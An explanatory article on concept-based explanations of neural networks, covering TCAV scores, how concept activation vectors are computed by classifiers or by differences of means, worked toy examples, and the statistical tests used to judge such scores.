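# Concept-based explanations of neural networks: supplied concepts, extracted concepts and the assumption of linearity

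## What a concept-based explanation measures

Concept-based explanations describe a neural network's predictions in terms of ideas that people have words for, such as "striped", "wheel" or "bearded", rather than input pixels. A typical result is a number for how strongly the concept "striped" influences an image classifier's prediction of "zebra". *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews more than thirty such methods and defines the field as associating natural-language concepts with vectors or subspaces in the space of a network's internal values. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Kim and colleagues tried it on ordinary image classifiers and on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, where they wanted to know whether the signs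 doctors look for also affect the network's grade.

### A classifier in two parts

The analyst chooses a layer at which to split a trained classifier into two functions. The first, f, covers everything up to that layer and turns an input x, such as an image, into a list of m numbers. This list, a = f(x), is called the activation, and it is a point in a space with m axes. The second function, the head, covers everything after the layer and turns the activation into one raw score per class. The raw score for class k is the logit hₖ(a), so the whole classifier computes hₖ(f(x)). A final step, outside the analysis, converts the logits into probabilities. Each choice of layer gives a different f and a different head. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) bases its common description of the field on this split.

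The head can be a large and crooked function, but close to any one activation a list of slopes describes it well. The gradient, written ∇hₖ(a), holds one slope per axis: how fast the logit rises when that number alone grows a little. A directional derivative is the slope for a small move along several axes at once. For a direction v of length one it is

∇hₖ(a) · v = the limit of [hₖ(a + εv) − hₖ(a)] / ε as ε shrinks to zero,

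where the dot means: multiply the two lists number by number and add up.

In a toy example, a layer has two activations, and the head multiplies them to produce a class logit, h(a) = a₁ × a₂. The direction v = (0.6, 0.8) represents "striped". At a = (2, 1), the gradient is (1, 2), so the directional derivative along v is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. A step of 0.01 along v moves the activation to (2.006, 1.008) and raises the logit from 2 to about 2.022, an increase of about 2.2 times the step. At a = (1, −2), the gradient is (−2, 1) and the derivative along v is −0.4, so a small step towards "striped" lowers the logit. When v is a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction computed from examples of the concept, this derivative is the concept sensitivity for that input. The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which the sensitivity is positive.

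### What was wrong with heatmaps

Researchers used gradients to explain classifiers before anyone applied them to concepts. A saliency map colours each pixel according to the slope of the logit with respect to that pixel, and related techniques called attribution methods produce similar heatmaps in other ways. Kim and colleagues objected that each map concerns a single picture, so a person who wants to know whether ears matter for "cat" must go through the maps one at a time and form an impression. They also objected that the person cannot choose the concept, since bright pixels around an ear may reflect its shape, its fur or its colour.

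Some heatmaps have the worse defect of not depending on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and redrew the maps. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Plain gradients and GradCAM did change, so the finding applies to particular methods, not to heatmaps in general.

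Kim and colleagues also tested whether people can learn anything from a map, using a task with a known answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a caption written into each image. In one training set the caption always named the class; in the others, random words replaced some or all of the correct captions. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, and its accuracy on images without captions showed roughly which it used. All four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption for cabs.

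Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then tried to tell from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network. Each worker was assigned one network, trained with either no caption noise or total noise, and did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, the worker saw four images with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales, and rated their own confidence. The workers identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. TCAV scores for the same networks closely matched the known answer. The comparison is a little uneven, though, because the workers judged only the maps, while Kim and colleagues compared the TCAV scores with the answer themselves.

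Heatmaps did better in other trials. In a 2020 user study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, they made people significantly better at predicting a classifier's output, though people still got only 60.7% right. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people, let them study a few images with the network's predictions and heatmaps, and then had them predict its output on new images without heatmaps. The score for each method was their accuracy divided by that of people who had trained without heatmaps, so 1 means no benefit. The best method scored 1.34 on huskies and wolves, where the network had learned to rely on the background, and 1.13 on two families of leaves. No method scored above 1 on kit foxes and red foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that a heatmap shows where the decisive region is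 but not what in it matters, which is little help when the heatmaps highlight the ears of both species.

That diagnosis is incomplete, because concepts did not help with the foxes either. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) put a concept-based method through the same test, and it scored 1.53 on the huskies and 1.15 on the leaves, above every heatmap, but 0.87 on the foxes. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) asked 240 people which attributes of computer-drawn animals a network relied on, and people did better with a plain grid of images sorted by logit than with automatically discovered concepts. Those concepts correlated only weakly with the logit (between 0.21 and 0.34), so the extraction may partly explain the result. Still, the evidence that concepts help people more than simpler aids is mixed. The stronger argument for concepts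 is that they let an analyst choose the question and get one answer for a whole class.

### Encoded and used

A concept-based explanation can measure whether a network encodes a concept or whether it uses the concept. A concept is encoded if someone can read it from the network's activations, usually by training a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from them whether the input shows the concept. It is used if changing it changes the network's prediction.

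Networks encode information that their task does not require. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks to classify by shape, texture or colour alone, while the other two features varied independently of the label. Linear probes could still decode the irrelevant features from the upper layers at better than the chance rate of one in seven. They could also do so in untrained networks with random weights, and training on the task weakened the irrelevant features without erasing them. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found the same in language. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe on one of these networks still distinguished past from present in new sentences 83% of the time, as often as a probe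 on a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors used as input. In a further comparison, starting from random vectors lowered probe accuracy to 60–63%, where chance is 50%.

A feature that a task does not require may still slightly affect a network's predictions. In the animal images used by Sixt and colleagues, the background colour was unrelated to the class, yet changing it flipped 2.6% of predictions, in no consistent direction. Testing whether a network uses a concept therefore requires changing the concept and seeing whether the predictions change. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this for language models by erasing a property from the activations, and reports that high probe accuracy does not mean the model uses the property.

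Changing a model's activations along the direction that best predicts a concept may not change the model's output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, gave the language model Llama-2-7B prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and looked for the person's birth year in the activations. They fitted a direction by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the error in reading the year. They then replaced one person's coordinate along that direction with another's and checked whether the predicted decade moved to the second person's. The swap had no effect, leaving the squared error at 13.7. The same swap reduced the error to 7.1 along a direction fitted with a penalty on large weights, and to 6.4 along one trained directly on the outcome of such swaps, so the model does use information about the birth year. But the least-squares direction had the lowest reading error,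 at 0.07, compared with 0.25 and 0.69 respectively for the other two.

The cause is how least squares assigns weights. When axes are uncorrelated, each axis's weight is its covariance with the target divided by its own variance. An axis with variance 10 and covariance 1 gets a weight of 0.1, while an axis with variance 0.01 and covariance 0.01 gets a weight of 1, although its correlation with the target is weaker. A penalty that adds 1 to both divisors changes the weights to about 0.09 and 0.01. Overfitting may contribute to the effect, since Emneby and colleagues fitted 4,096 weights to 8,000 prompts and measured the reading error on the same prompts. But the gap also appeared in a toy network for which they could list every input up to a set length, so sampling noise cannot explain it there.

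The gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses is often a matter of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a probe that reads truthfulness from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features, which are recurring directions that a second network had learned from the activations. Only about 12% of the features that weighed most in the probe were also among those to which the model's answer, "True" or "False", was most sensitive. Removing these shared features flipped between 13 and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing the same number of random features flipped 1%.

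Concept sensitivity falls on the "used" side of this distinction because it measures how the logit responds when the activations move along the concept's direction. But that direction was fitted to detect the concept, and it may also capture other properties. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes a dataset in which vertical lines tend to be red and horizontal lines green. A network that has learned only the orientation of the lines still gets a high TCAV score for colour.

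### Two sources of concepts, two linear steps

In the original method, a person supplies a concept set of examples that show the concept and a reference set of random or contrasting examples. The concept need not be among the network's classes or its training data. For one test, Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine and found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. The method can test only concepts that someone has thought of and found examples for.

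Alternatively, an algorithm finds patterns that recur in the activations, and a person then names them by looking at typical examples. ACE, an early method of this kind, clusters pieces of images; CRAFT, by Fel and colleagues, breaks activations down into a small number of shared components. Such methods can find concepts that nobody would have thought to test. When a standard network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", CRAFT traced the label to two components, which Fel and colleagues named "dirt" and "ski pants". Ski pants are common in pictures of people shovelling snow. The names are people's interpretations of the examples, and a component may not match any single word.

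Whether a concept is supplied or extracted, most methods treat it as one direction, v, in activation space, so that an input shows more of the concept the further its activation lies along v. For a CAV, v is perpendicular to the flat boundary that a linear classifier draws between the concept examples and the random ones (*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, 2025). Schwalbe gives a practical reason for preferring a linear method, which is that an explanation should not add a second opaque model to the first. Linear probes also work surprisingly well in many networks. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) points out that these successes do not explain why linear methods should work on deep nonlinear models, and offers a theory.

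The other linear step, local linearisation, replaces the head with its gradient at one activation, as if the head were a straight-line function there. In the toy head, this approximation is less accurate for longer steps. From (2, 1), a step of length 1 along v raises the logit by 2.68, compared with the 2.2 predicted from the gradient. A step of length 5 leads to (5, 5) and raises the logit by 23, compared with a predicted 11. Fel and colleagues also warn that the gradients of large networks are noisy, and more so the further the chosen layer is from the output.

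## From example images to a direction

In the toy head, the direction (0.6, 0.8) stood for "striped" by assumption. In practice, an analyst has to compute the direction from example images. The two main ways to do so can give concept sensitivities with opposite signs on the same images.

### Fitting a boundary

For "striped", Kim and colleagues suggest photographs of striped objects as the concept set and random photographs as the reference set. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) tried different numbers of images on three networks and recommend at least 60 per concept, twice as many as in the "dumbbell" test.

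The analyst runs these images through the network up to the chosen layer and records the activations. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image classifiers, the activations form a grid with a list of numbers for each position in the picture. Kim and colleagues flatten this grid into a single long list. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, has 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 numbers each, so its flattened activation space has 100,352 axes. Stripes in the top left corner therefore lie along different axes from stripes in the bottom right. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found in *Probing the Probes* that CAVs generally match their concepts better when the method treats all positions alike.

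Next, the analyst trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. For activations a, the classifier computes the score w · a + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and it classifies the concept as present when the score is positive. The boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero, and w is perpendicular to it. Suppose a layer has two axes and training gives w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The points (1, 0.5) and (−1, 2) both score zero, so the boundary is the line through them. The step from the second point to the first is (2, −1.5), and its dot product with w is 6 − 6 = 0, so w is perpendicular to the boundary. Dividing w by its length, 5, gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8).

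Classifiers differ in how they choose w and b. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability and makes the correct labels as probable as possible. A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary with the widest empty strip around it and penalizes each example inside the strip or on the wrong side. The original TCAV code uses a linear SVM by default, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*.

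The choice matters because the examples rarely determine a single boundary. With 100 images in a space of 100,000 axes, countless flat boundaries separate the two sets perfectly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes for 148 kinds of object on ResNet50's activations, using 50 images with the object and 50 without, and every probe classified all of its training images correctly. Different training algorithms can therefore produce quite different weights, even for the same type of classifier.

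Perfect separation of the training images is therefore not evidence that the network encodes the concept, so analysts check accuracy on held-out images. Kim and colleagues used this check to compare layers and found that colours were easy to detect throughout the network, while accuracy for objects rose towards the output. Schmalwasser and colleagues tracked textures while a ResNet50 was learning and ranked them by how early and how reliably a CAV could detect them. The texture "wave" ranked 1st in the earliest of the network's four blocks of layers and 32nd in the last, so a late layer would be a poor choice for its CAV.

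Good held-out accuracy does not show which property a classifier detects. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a probe for a concept such as "horse", then collected 50 images without horses that the probe wrongly classified as containing one. They trained a second probe to distinguish these images from other images without horses. Probes trained this way saw no examples of the concept, yet they detected it in new images with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. They conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that merely accompany the concept. However, the selection of images favours this result, because images chosen for their high scores on the first probe will tend to produce a second probe that resembles it, whatever the first one detects.

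An analyst can also use a CAV to sort images. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their cosine similarity to a CAV for "CEO". Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The top three pictures showed pinstripes, perhaps because the CAV represents the suits and ties that chief executives wear as well as the job.

### Contrasting two concepts

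A CAV describes a contrast between a concept set and a reference set, so its meaning depends on both. When the references are random photographs, related concepts such as brown hair and black hair often get similar CAVs. For finer distinctions, Kim and colleagues use one concept as the reference set for the other. With black hair as the reference for brown hair, this gives a relative CAV that points from black to brown, and an image's position along it shows which of the two it resembles more. With three textures, they contrast stripes with a pooled set of dots and meshes, and do the same for dots and for meshes. Many of their results, including those for zebras and diabetic retinopathy, use relative CAVs.

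However, a relative CAV measures only the effect of one concept relative to the other. Swapping the two sets of images reverses the vector, so if a small step towards brown hair raises a logit, the same step towards black hair must lower it by an equal amount. Both hair colours might raise the logit compared with a bald head, but a relative CAV cannot show this.

Closely matched references can also give less accurate CAVs. Schmalwasser and colleagues computed CAVs for medical signs in chest X-rays and tried using X-rays whose written reports explicitly ruled out the sign as the references. Accuracy was lower than with random X-rays for all three ways of computing the CAV. They suspect a problem with how they sampled the images.

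### Subtracting the means

A simpler method needs no classifier. The analyst averages the activations of the concept set to get μ₊, averages those of the reference set to get μ₋, and subtracts:

v = μ₊ − μ₋.

Scaling v to length one gives the CAV. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* credits this approach to a 2019 work by Martin. *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing saliency maps of concepts, uses this approach because it is more robust to perturbations than an SVM.

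Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, arrive at the same formula by reversing the prediction. A classifier predicts the label from the activation, whereas they predict the activation from the label. For each axis j separately, they fit

aⱼ = hⱼt + bⱼ,

where t is 1 for a concept example and 0 for a reference example. The best slope, hⱼ, is the covariance of aⱼ and t divided by the variance of t. Because t has only two values, this equals the difference between the two means on axis j. Pahde and colleagues call the list of slopes a pattern-CAV, and they call the weights of a classifier a filter-CAV.

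FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the mean of all the examples, μ, from μ₊, so v has the direction of μ₊ − μ, which is the same as that of μ₊ − μ₋. If reference examples make up a share r of the total, then μ = (1 − r)μ₊ + rμ₋, so μ₊ − μ = r(μ₊ − μ₋), and scaling to length one removes the factor r.

Subtraction is much faster than training an SVM. In tests on eight image networks, with 60 concept images and 60 random ones, FastCAV was on average 46.4 times faster, and up to 63.6 times. For a late layer of the network EVA-G/14, with 812,416 axes, the time per CAV fell from 283 seconds to 4.7. Kim and colleagues recompute each CAV with fresh random images, typically 500 times, to check that its score is stable. For the EVA-G/14 layer, 500 CAVs would take about 39 hours with an SVM and 39 minutes with FastCAV.

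FastCAV was faster than the SVM and about as accurate. On held-out images, FastCAV was more accurate in 43.6% of cases and the SVM in 36.9%, and their accuracies differed by more than 25 percentage points in only 2.8%. The two methods produced similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity between 0.81 and 0.90 depending on the network. Their TCAV scores were also similar. For the class "ladybug" in the classifier GoogLeNet, for instance, polka dots and stripes scored higher than zigzags with both methods. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore present FastCAV as a drop-in replacement for the SVM.

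### Why a classifier's weights can point away from the concept

Pahde and colleagues see a deeper difference between the two methods. A classifier has to separate two sets of examples, and any variation unrelated to the concept makes that harder, so its weights also act to cancel this variation.

Suppose the second axis of a layer measures brightness. The first axis rises by 1 when a picture has stripes, but it also rises with brightness and has some noise of its own. Brightness and noise each have a variance of 1, and they are independent of each other and of the stripes. The means of the striped and reference examples then differ by (1, 0), and both sets have the covariance matrix

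Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]].

The variances of the two axes are 2 and 1, and brightness gives them a covariance of 1.

Stripes are easier to detect after subtracting brightness. On the first axis alone, the two means are 1 apart and the variance is 2. On a₁ − a₂, the means are still 1 apart, but brightness cancels out and the variance is only 1. If the variation follows a normal distribution and the two sets are equally large, the best cut-off classifies 64% of examples correctly on the first axis and 69% on a₁ − a₂. Fisher's linear discriminant, Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), gives the best weights. Here Σ⁻¹ is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], and multiplying it by the difference in means, (1, 0), gives (1, −1).

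These weights are right for detecting stripes, but they do not describe what happens when stripes appear. A step along (1, −1) adds stripes and also removes brightness. Suppose the gradient of the "zebra" logit is (1, 2), so the logit rises with stripes and even more with brightness. Along the difference of means, (1, 0), the concept sensitivity is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1. Along the classifier's direction, scaled to length one as (0.707, −0.707), it is 0.707 − 1.414 = −0.707, so stripes seem to count against "zebra". If the gradient were the same for every zebra picture, the TCAV score would be 1 with the first direction and 0 with the second.

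The scale of the axes is another problem, because it affects the two methods differently. Suppose both give the direction (1, 1), and then the first axis is rescaled to make its values ten times larger. The difference of means becomes (10, 1), which matches the concept's effect on the rescaled activations. Logistic regression without a penalty on its weights now makes the same predictions with a tenth of the old weight on that axis, so its direction becomes (0.1, 1). Pahde and colleagues prove this for any scaling factor. Rescaling the activations before training helps, but they note that people who compute CAVs usually skip this.

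Brain-imaging researchers had already met this problem when interpreting the weights of classifiers trained on brain signals. They multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, a remedy that *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* credits to Haufe and colleagues. In the stripes example, multiplying (1, −1) by Σ gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), the difference of means.

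The difference of means ignores unrelated variation only if that variation has the same average in both sets. If the striped pictures are also brighter than the references by 0.5 on average, the means differ by (1.5, 0.5), which points partly towards brightness. Fisher's formula then gives (1, −0.5), which points partly away from brightness. The correct direction is (1, 0), and the remedy is to choose references that match the concept set in brightness.

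Although the two methods can disagree this much, Schmalwasser and colleagues found very similar vectors, probably because they had few examples and a great many axes. 120 images are too few to estimate the covariances among hundreds of thousands of axes well. When they applied Fisher's full formula anyway, it was less accurate than FastCAV on held-out images for seven of the eight networks.

An SVM does not estimate the covariances explicitly. Its weight vector is a weighted sum of the examples that lie on the edge of the margin between the two sets, inside it or on the wrong side, with concept examples added and references subtracted. In spaces this large, most examples are included in the sum. In a separate count with 50 images per set, between 52% and 88% of the concept images and between 79% and nearly 100% of the random ones were included, depending on the network. If every example had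 the same weight, the sum would point along the difference of means.

Similar vectors can still give different sensitivities. If two vectors of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.85, the second has a component of length 0.53 perpendicular to the first. If the logit changes steeply in that perpendicular direction, the two sensitivities can have opposite signs.

### Tests with a known direction

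In ordinary images, nobody knows the true direction of a concept. Pahde and colleagues therefore built datasets in which they could add or remove the concept. In ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, they printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures, which encouraged networks to use the timestamp as a shortcut. In a set of 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, used for estimating bone age, they brightened 20% of the images in one of five age groups.

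They made a third dataset with FunnyBirds, a tool for drawing artificial birds. Each of its ten classes was defined by one part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. All other parts were random, so a network could classify the birds only by the defining part.

To find the true direction, they fed the network two versions of the same picture, one with the concept and one without, and subtracted the second activation from the first. For the birds, they replaced the defining part with a random alternative. They then measured alignment, which is the average cosine similarity between a CAV and these differences, and separability, which is how well the CAV ranks pictures with the concept above pictures without it.

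The difference of means had significantly better alignment than the SVM at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on all three datasets. The SVM had better separability. Other networks and other linear classifiers showed the same trends. For the timestamp, the difference of means was also more robust when Pahde and colleagues used fewer examples or mislabelled some of them. They also tried CRAFT's extracted components on the timestamp. The best one was closer to the true direction than the SVM's CAV, but not as close as the difference of means.

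The alignment result follows partly from how the test defines the true direction. Pahde and colleagues define it by the average change when the concept is added, and the difference between the two sets' means estimates that same change if the sets differ only in the concept. This definition suits concept sensitivity, which is meant to show how the logit responds to more of the concept. But the result would be less convincing if resemblance to this target were the only evidence.

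The TCAV scores provide a more independent check, because the bird dataset is designed to force the networks to use the defining parts. Pahde and colleagues measured how far each score was from 0.5, the value for a concept with no consistent influence. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means gave an average distance of 0.5 over the ten classes, the largest possible, while the classifier-based CAVs gave smaller distances. Most of those classifiers were more than 90% accurate on held-out images, so the problem could not be detected from their accuracy.

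Maps of the sensitivity at each position in the picture suggest why. In VGG16, sensitivity to the SVM's CAV for a wing was positive on the wing, but negative values scattered elsewhere could outweigh it and make the total negative. A third network, ResNet18, reached the maximum with every type of CAV, probably because its sensitivity was positive across the picture. One drawback of the measure is that a score of 0 is as far from 0.5 as a score of 1, so a CAV can do well on it by being consistent even when the sign is wrong.

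Pahde and colleagues also used the CAVs to make networks unlearn a shortcut. They trained each network further with a penalty on the square of its concept sensitivity, to reduce its reliance on whatever the CAV represents. They then tested the networks on skin pictures that all had a timestamp. VGG16 classified 28% of these correctly before the correction, 36% after a correction with the SVM's CAV and 69% after one with the difference of means. On clean pictures, its accuracy fell from 82% to 81% with the SVM's CAV and to 80% with the difference of means.

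This is strong evidence for the difference of means because the outcome measured is the network's own accuracy, not the similarity between vectors. On the same task, however, its advantage over the SVM was 12 percentage points for a vision transformer but only 3 for ResNet50. For band-aids, which appear naturally in some of the skin photographs, the choice of CAV made almost no difference to accuracy.

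### What classifiers do better

Classifiers remain better for detecting whether a concept is present in an image. Pahde and colleagues recommend them for post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which describe each input by its position along a set of CAVs and use another linear classifier to predict the class from those positions. These models need a precise boundary for each concept, and their final classifier can compensate for slightly inaccurate directions.

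The difference of means can also miss a concept that the network encodes. At one late layer of the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Schmalwasser and colleagues found a case where the SVM was 95% accurate and FastCAV only 55%, barely better than guessing. They believe this happens when the two means are close together compared with the spread of the examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the same situation in language models, where two sets of activations can overlap considerably along the line between their means even though a linear classifier separates them fairly well.

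An analyst can therefore use both methods on the same examples, training a classifier to check whether the network encodes the concept and using the difference of means to measure how the logit responds to it. If no flat boundary separates the two sets, a linear classifier will miss the concept even when the network encodes it.

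## From a direction to a score of influence

A CAV describes where a concept lies in a layer, but not whether the network's output depends on the concept. Kim and colleagues measure that dependence with the concept sensitivity, the slope of the logit for class k along the CAV v:

S(x) = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs with a positive sensitivity, for example the share of zebra photographs for which a small step towards stripes would raise the "zebra" logit.

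To get the gradient, the analyst runs each photograph forward through the network and then works backwards from the logit to the chosen layer. The gradient does not depend on the CAV, so the analyst can reuse the same gradients for any number of concepts at that layer.

### What counting signs discards

Suppose a layer has two axes and the head is

h(a) = max(a₁, 0) − 0.5a₂.

The function max(a₁, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is a standard component of image classifiers. The CAV is again (0.6, 0.8). Where a₁ is positive, the gradient is (1, −0.5) and the sensitivity is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Where a₁ is negative, the logit no longer responds to it, so the gradient is (0, −0.5) and the sensitivity is −0.4. The value of a₂ makes no difference to the gradient. Five inputs of the class then give:

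| a₁ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Counted as positive | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

If three of five inputs have a sensitivity of 0.2 to a concept and the other two have a sensitivity of −0.4, the TCAV score is 3/5 = 0.6, which suggests that the concept favours the class. The mean sensitivity is (3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.4)/5 = −0.04, which suggests that the concept counts slightly against the class. The results differ because the TCAV score counts how many sensitivities are positive and ignores their size.

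The score can stay the same when the weight on a₂ changes, even if the mean sensitivity changes sign. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the two sensitivities are 0.52 and −0.08, and their mean over the five inputs is 0.28. With a weight of 0.7, they are 0.04 and −0.56, and the mean is −0.2. The score is 0.6 in both cases. A small change in the weight can also change the score sharply. Raising the weight from 0.74 to 0.76 lowers each sensitivity by only 0.016, but the positive ones go from 0.008 to −0.008 and the score drops from 0.6 to 0. Smoothed scores, such as the one that Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) propose in *α-TCAV*, avoid the jump by counting a sensitivity near zero as about half a positive one.

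The same thing happens in real networks. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the explanation library Captum, tests the concept "striped" on 50 zebra photographs with the classifier GoogLeNet. Across three layers and two sets of random reference images, all six scores lie between 0.98 and 1. A second measure, which includes the size of the sensitivities, ranges from 1.08 to 2.20. The lowest and highest values come from the same layer, where the score is exactly 1 with either reference set.

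Kim and colleagues point out that their score uses only the sign of the directional derivative and that an analyst could choose a measure that includes its size. *CEBaB* (2022), which estimates how real-world concepts affect language models, uses such a measure. It maps the raw derivative into the range from −1 to 1 so that it can be compared with differences between probabilities.

Signs do have an advantage, because the size of a sensitivity depends on the units of the layer. If someone doubled all the activations in a layer and halved the weights applied to them, the network would compute the same function, but every sensitivity would be half as large, with its sign unchanged. Sizes are therefore hard to compare between layers, and a few inputs with very steep gradients can dominate their average. Reporting the mean sensitivity next to the score takes no extra work and would expose cases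 like the five inputs above.

### Reading 0, 0.5 and 1

Schnoor and colleagues interpret a score near 1 as a mostly positive influence, near 0.5 as neutral and near 0 as mostly negative. A score of 1 means that a small step towards the concept would raise the logit for every input of the class, though perhaps by very little. If one concept scores 0.9 and another 0.7, a small step towards the first would raise the logit for more inputs, but not necessarily by a larger amount. A score of 0.8 does not mean that the concept accounts for 80% of the prediction.

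Because the count includes only sensitivities above zero, a score of 0 may mean that the concept lowers the logit for every input or that it has no effect at all. Scores between 0 and 1 are ambiguous in the same way. With the CAV (1, 0) in the example, the sensitivities are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the score is again 0.6, although this concept never lowers the logit.

A low score for one class is also no evidence that the concept supports another. In *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) studied a network that distinguishes left from right fist movements in recordings of brain activity. Signals caused by eye movements had a low score for "left fist", but Madsen and colleagues warn that these signals need not favour "right fist", since they may make both movements harder to recognize. The score for "left fist" is computed only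 on recordings of that movement. Similarly, the score for "zebra" is computed only on zebras, so it does not show whether adding stripes to a horse would change the prediction to "zebra".

According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, a random direction scores 0.5 on average. Pahde and colleagues expect the same score from a network that is insensitive to the concept, which holds if the network's small leftover sensitivities are positive as often as negative. But a concept with a large influence can also score 0.5. For example, "yellow" might strongly raise the "taxi" logit for photographs from New York and lower it for photographs from London. With equal numbers of each, the score would be 0.5.

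The score loses even more information when the head is linear. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the score can then be only 0 or 1. If hₖ(a) = w · a + b, the gradient is w at every activation, so every input has the same sensitivity, w · v. Without the max, the head in the example becomes a₁ − 0.5a₂, all five sensitivities are 0.2 and the score is 1. If 0.5 is changed to 0.74, the sensitivities all fall to 0.008, but the score is still 1. Many common image classifiers, including ResNet and DenseNet, end in a linear head, which averages over the positions in the picture and then applies a single linear layer. *E-TCAV* saves time there by computing a single dot product instead of all the gradients.

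The result also affects comparisons between layers. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) observed in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* that scores move away from 0.5 as the chosen layer gets closer to the output. They attribute this to the head, which has fewer layers left and is closer to a linear function. Kim and colleagues found that concepts of race had a stronger signal for "ping-pong ball" in layers closer to the output, and they interpret scores there as a sign of more direct influence. A more linear head could produce the same pattern even if the concept mattered equally at every layer.

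### The test against chance

Any two sets of images yield a CAV, including two sets picked at random, and that CAV yields a score. Kim and colleagues guard against this with their repeated runs, typically 500, which keep the concept set and change only the random references. They apply a two-sided t-test to the resulting scores, with the null hypothesis that the average score is 0.5:

t = (m − 0.5) / (s / √n),

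where m is the average of the n scores and s is their standard deviation. They reject the null hypothesis if a value of t this far from zero would be sufficiently improbable when the true average is 0.5. To allow for testing more than one hypothesis, they divide the usual threshold by two, a Bonferroni correction. An analyst who tests several concepts at many layers carries out far more than two tests and needs a stricter threshold.

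The t-test can detect an unstable direction. Aslam and colleagues trained a network to recognize blond hair and computed 30 CAVs for "necktie" with a support vector machine. For the class "not blond", at the last convolutional block of the classifier Inception V3, the scores had a mean of 0.533 and a standard deviation of 0.507. Only averaging and a linear layer follow this block, so the influence measured with a given CAV has the same sign for every photograph, and its score must be 0 or 1. The CAVs therefore produced 16 ones and 14 zeros, which means that nearly half of them indicated the opposite influence from the rest. The t-test found no significant difference from 0.5. When the CAVs were computed from the difference of means instead, every score was 1.

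A significant result is much less informative, because with 500 runs the test detects tiny deviations from 0.5. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, then t = 4.5 and the probability of such a result by chance is about 1 in 100,000. With 10 runs and the same average and standard deviation, t is 0.6, which is not significant.

A more serious problem is that the 500 runs all use the same concept images, so they are not independent evidence about the concept. With the difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋, for example, a new reference set changes only μ₋. If the "concept" images are a random handful, their average will differ from the overall average by chance, and that same difference will enter all 500 CAVs. The scores will then tend to fall on the same side of 0.5, and with enough runs the meaningless concept will be significant under the t-test.

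Pfau and colleagues found many such positives. They picked two pairs of a concept and a class that seemed unrelated, colour for "apron" and texture for "great white shark", and applied TCAV to five layers of GoogLeNet. Every test was significant. They propose instead a permutation test that shuffles the labels of the concept images and the comparison images, trains a CAV on the shuffled sets and computes its score. After 500 shuffles, the p-value is the share of these scores at least as far from 0.5 as the score obtained with the original labels.

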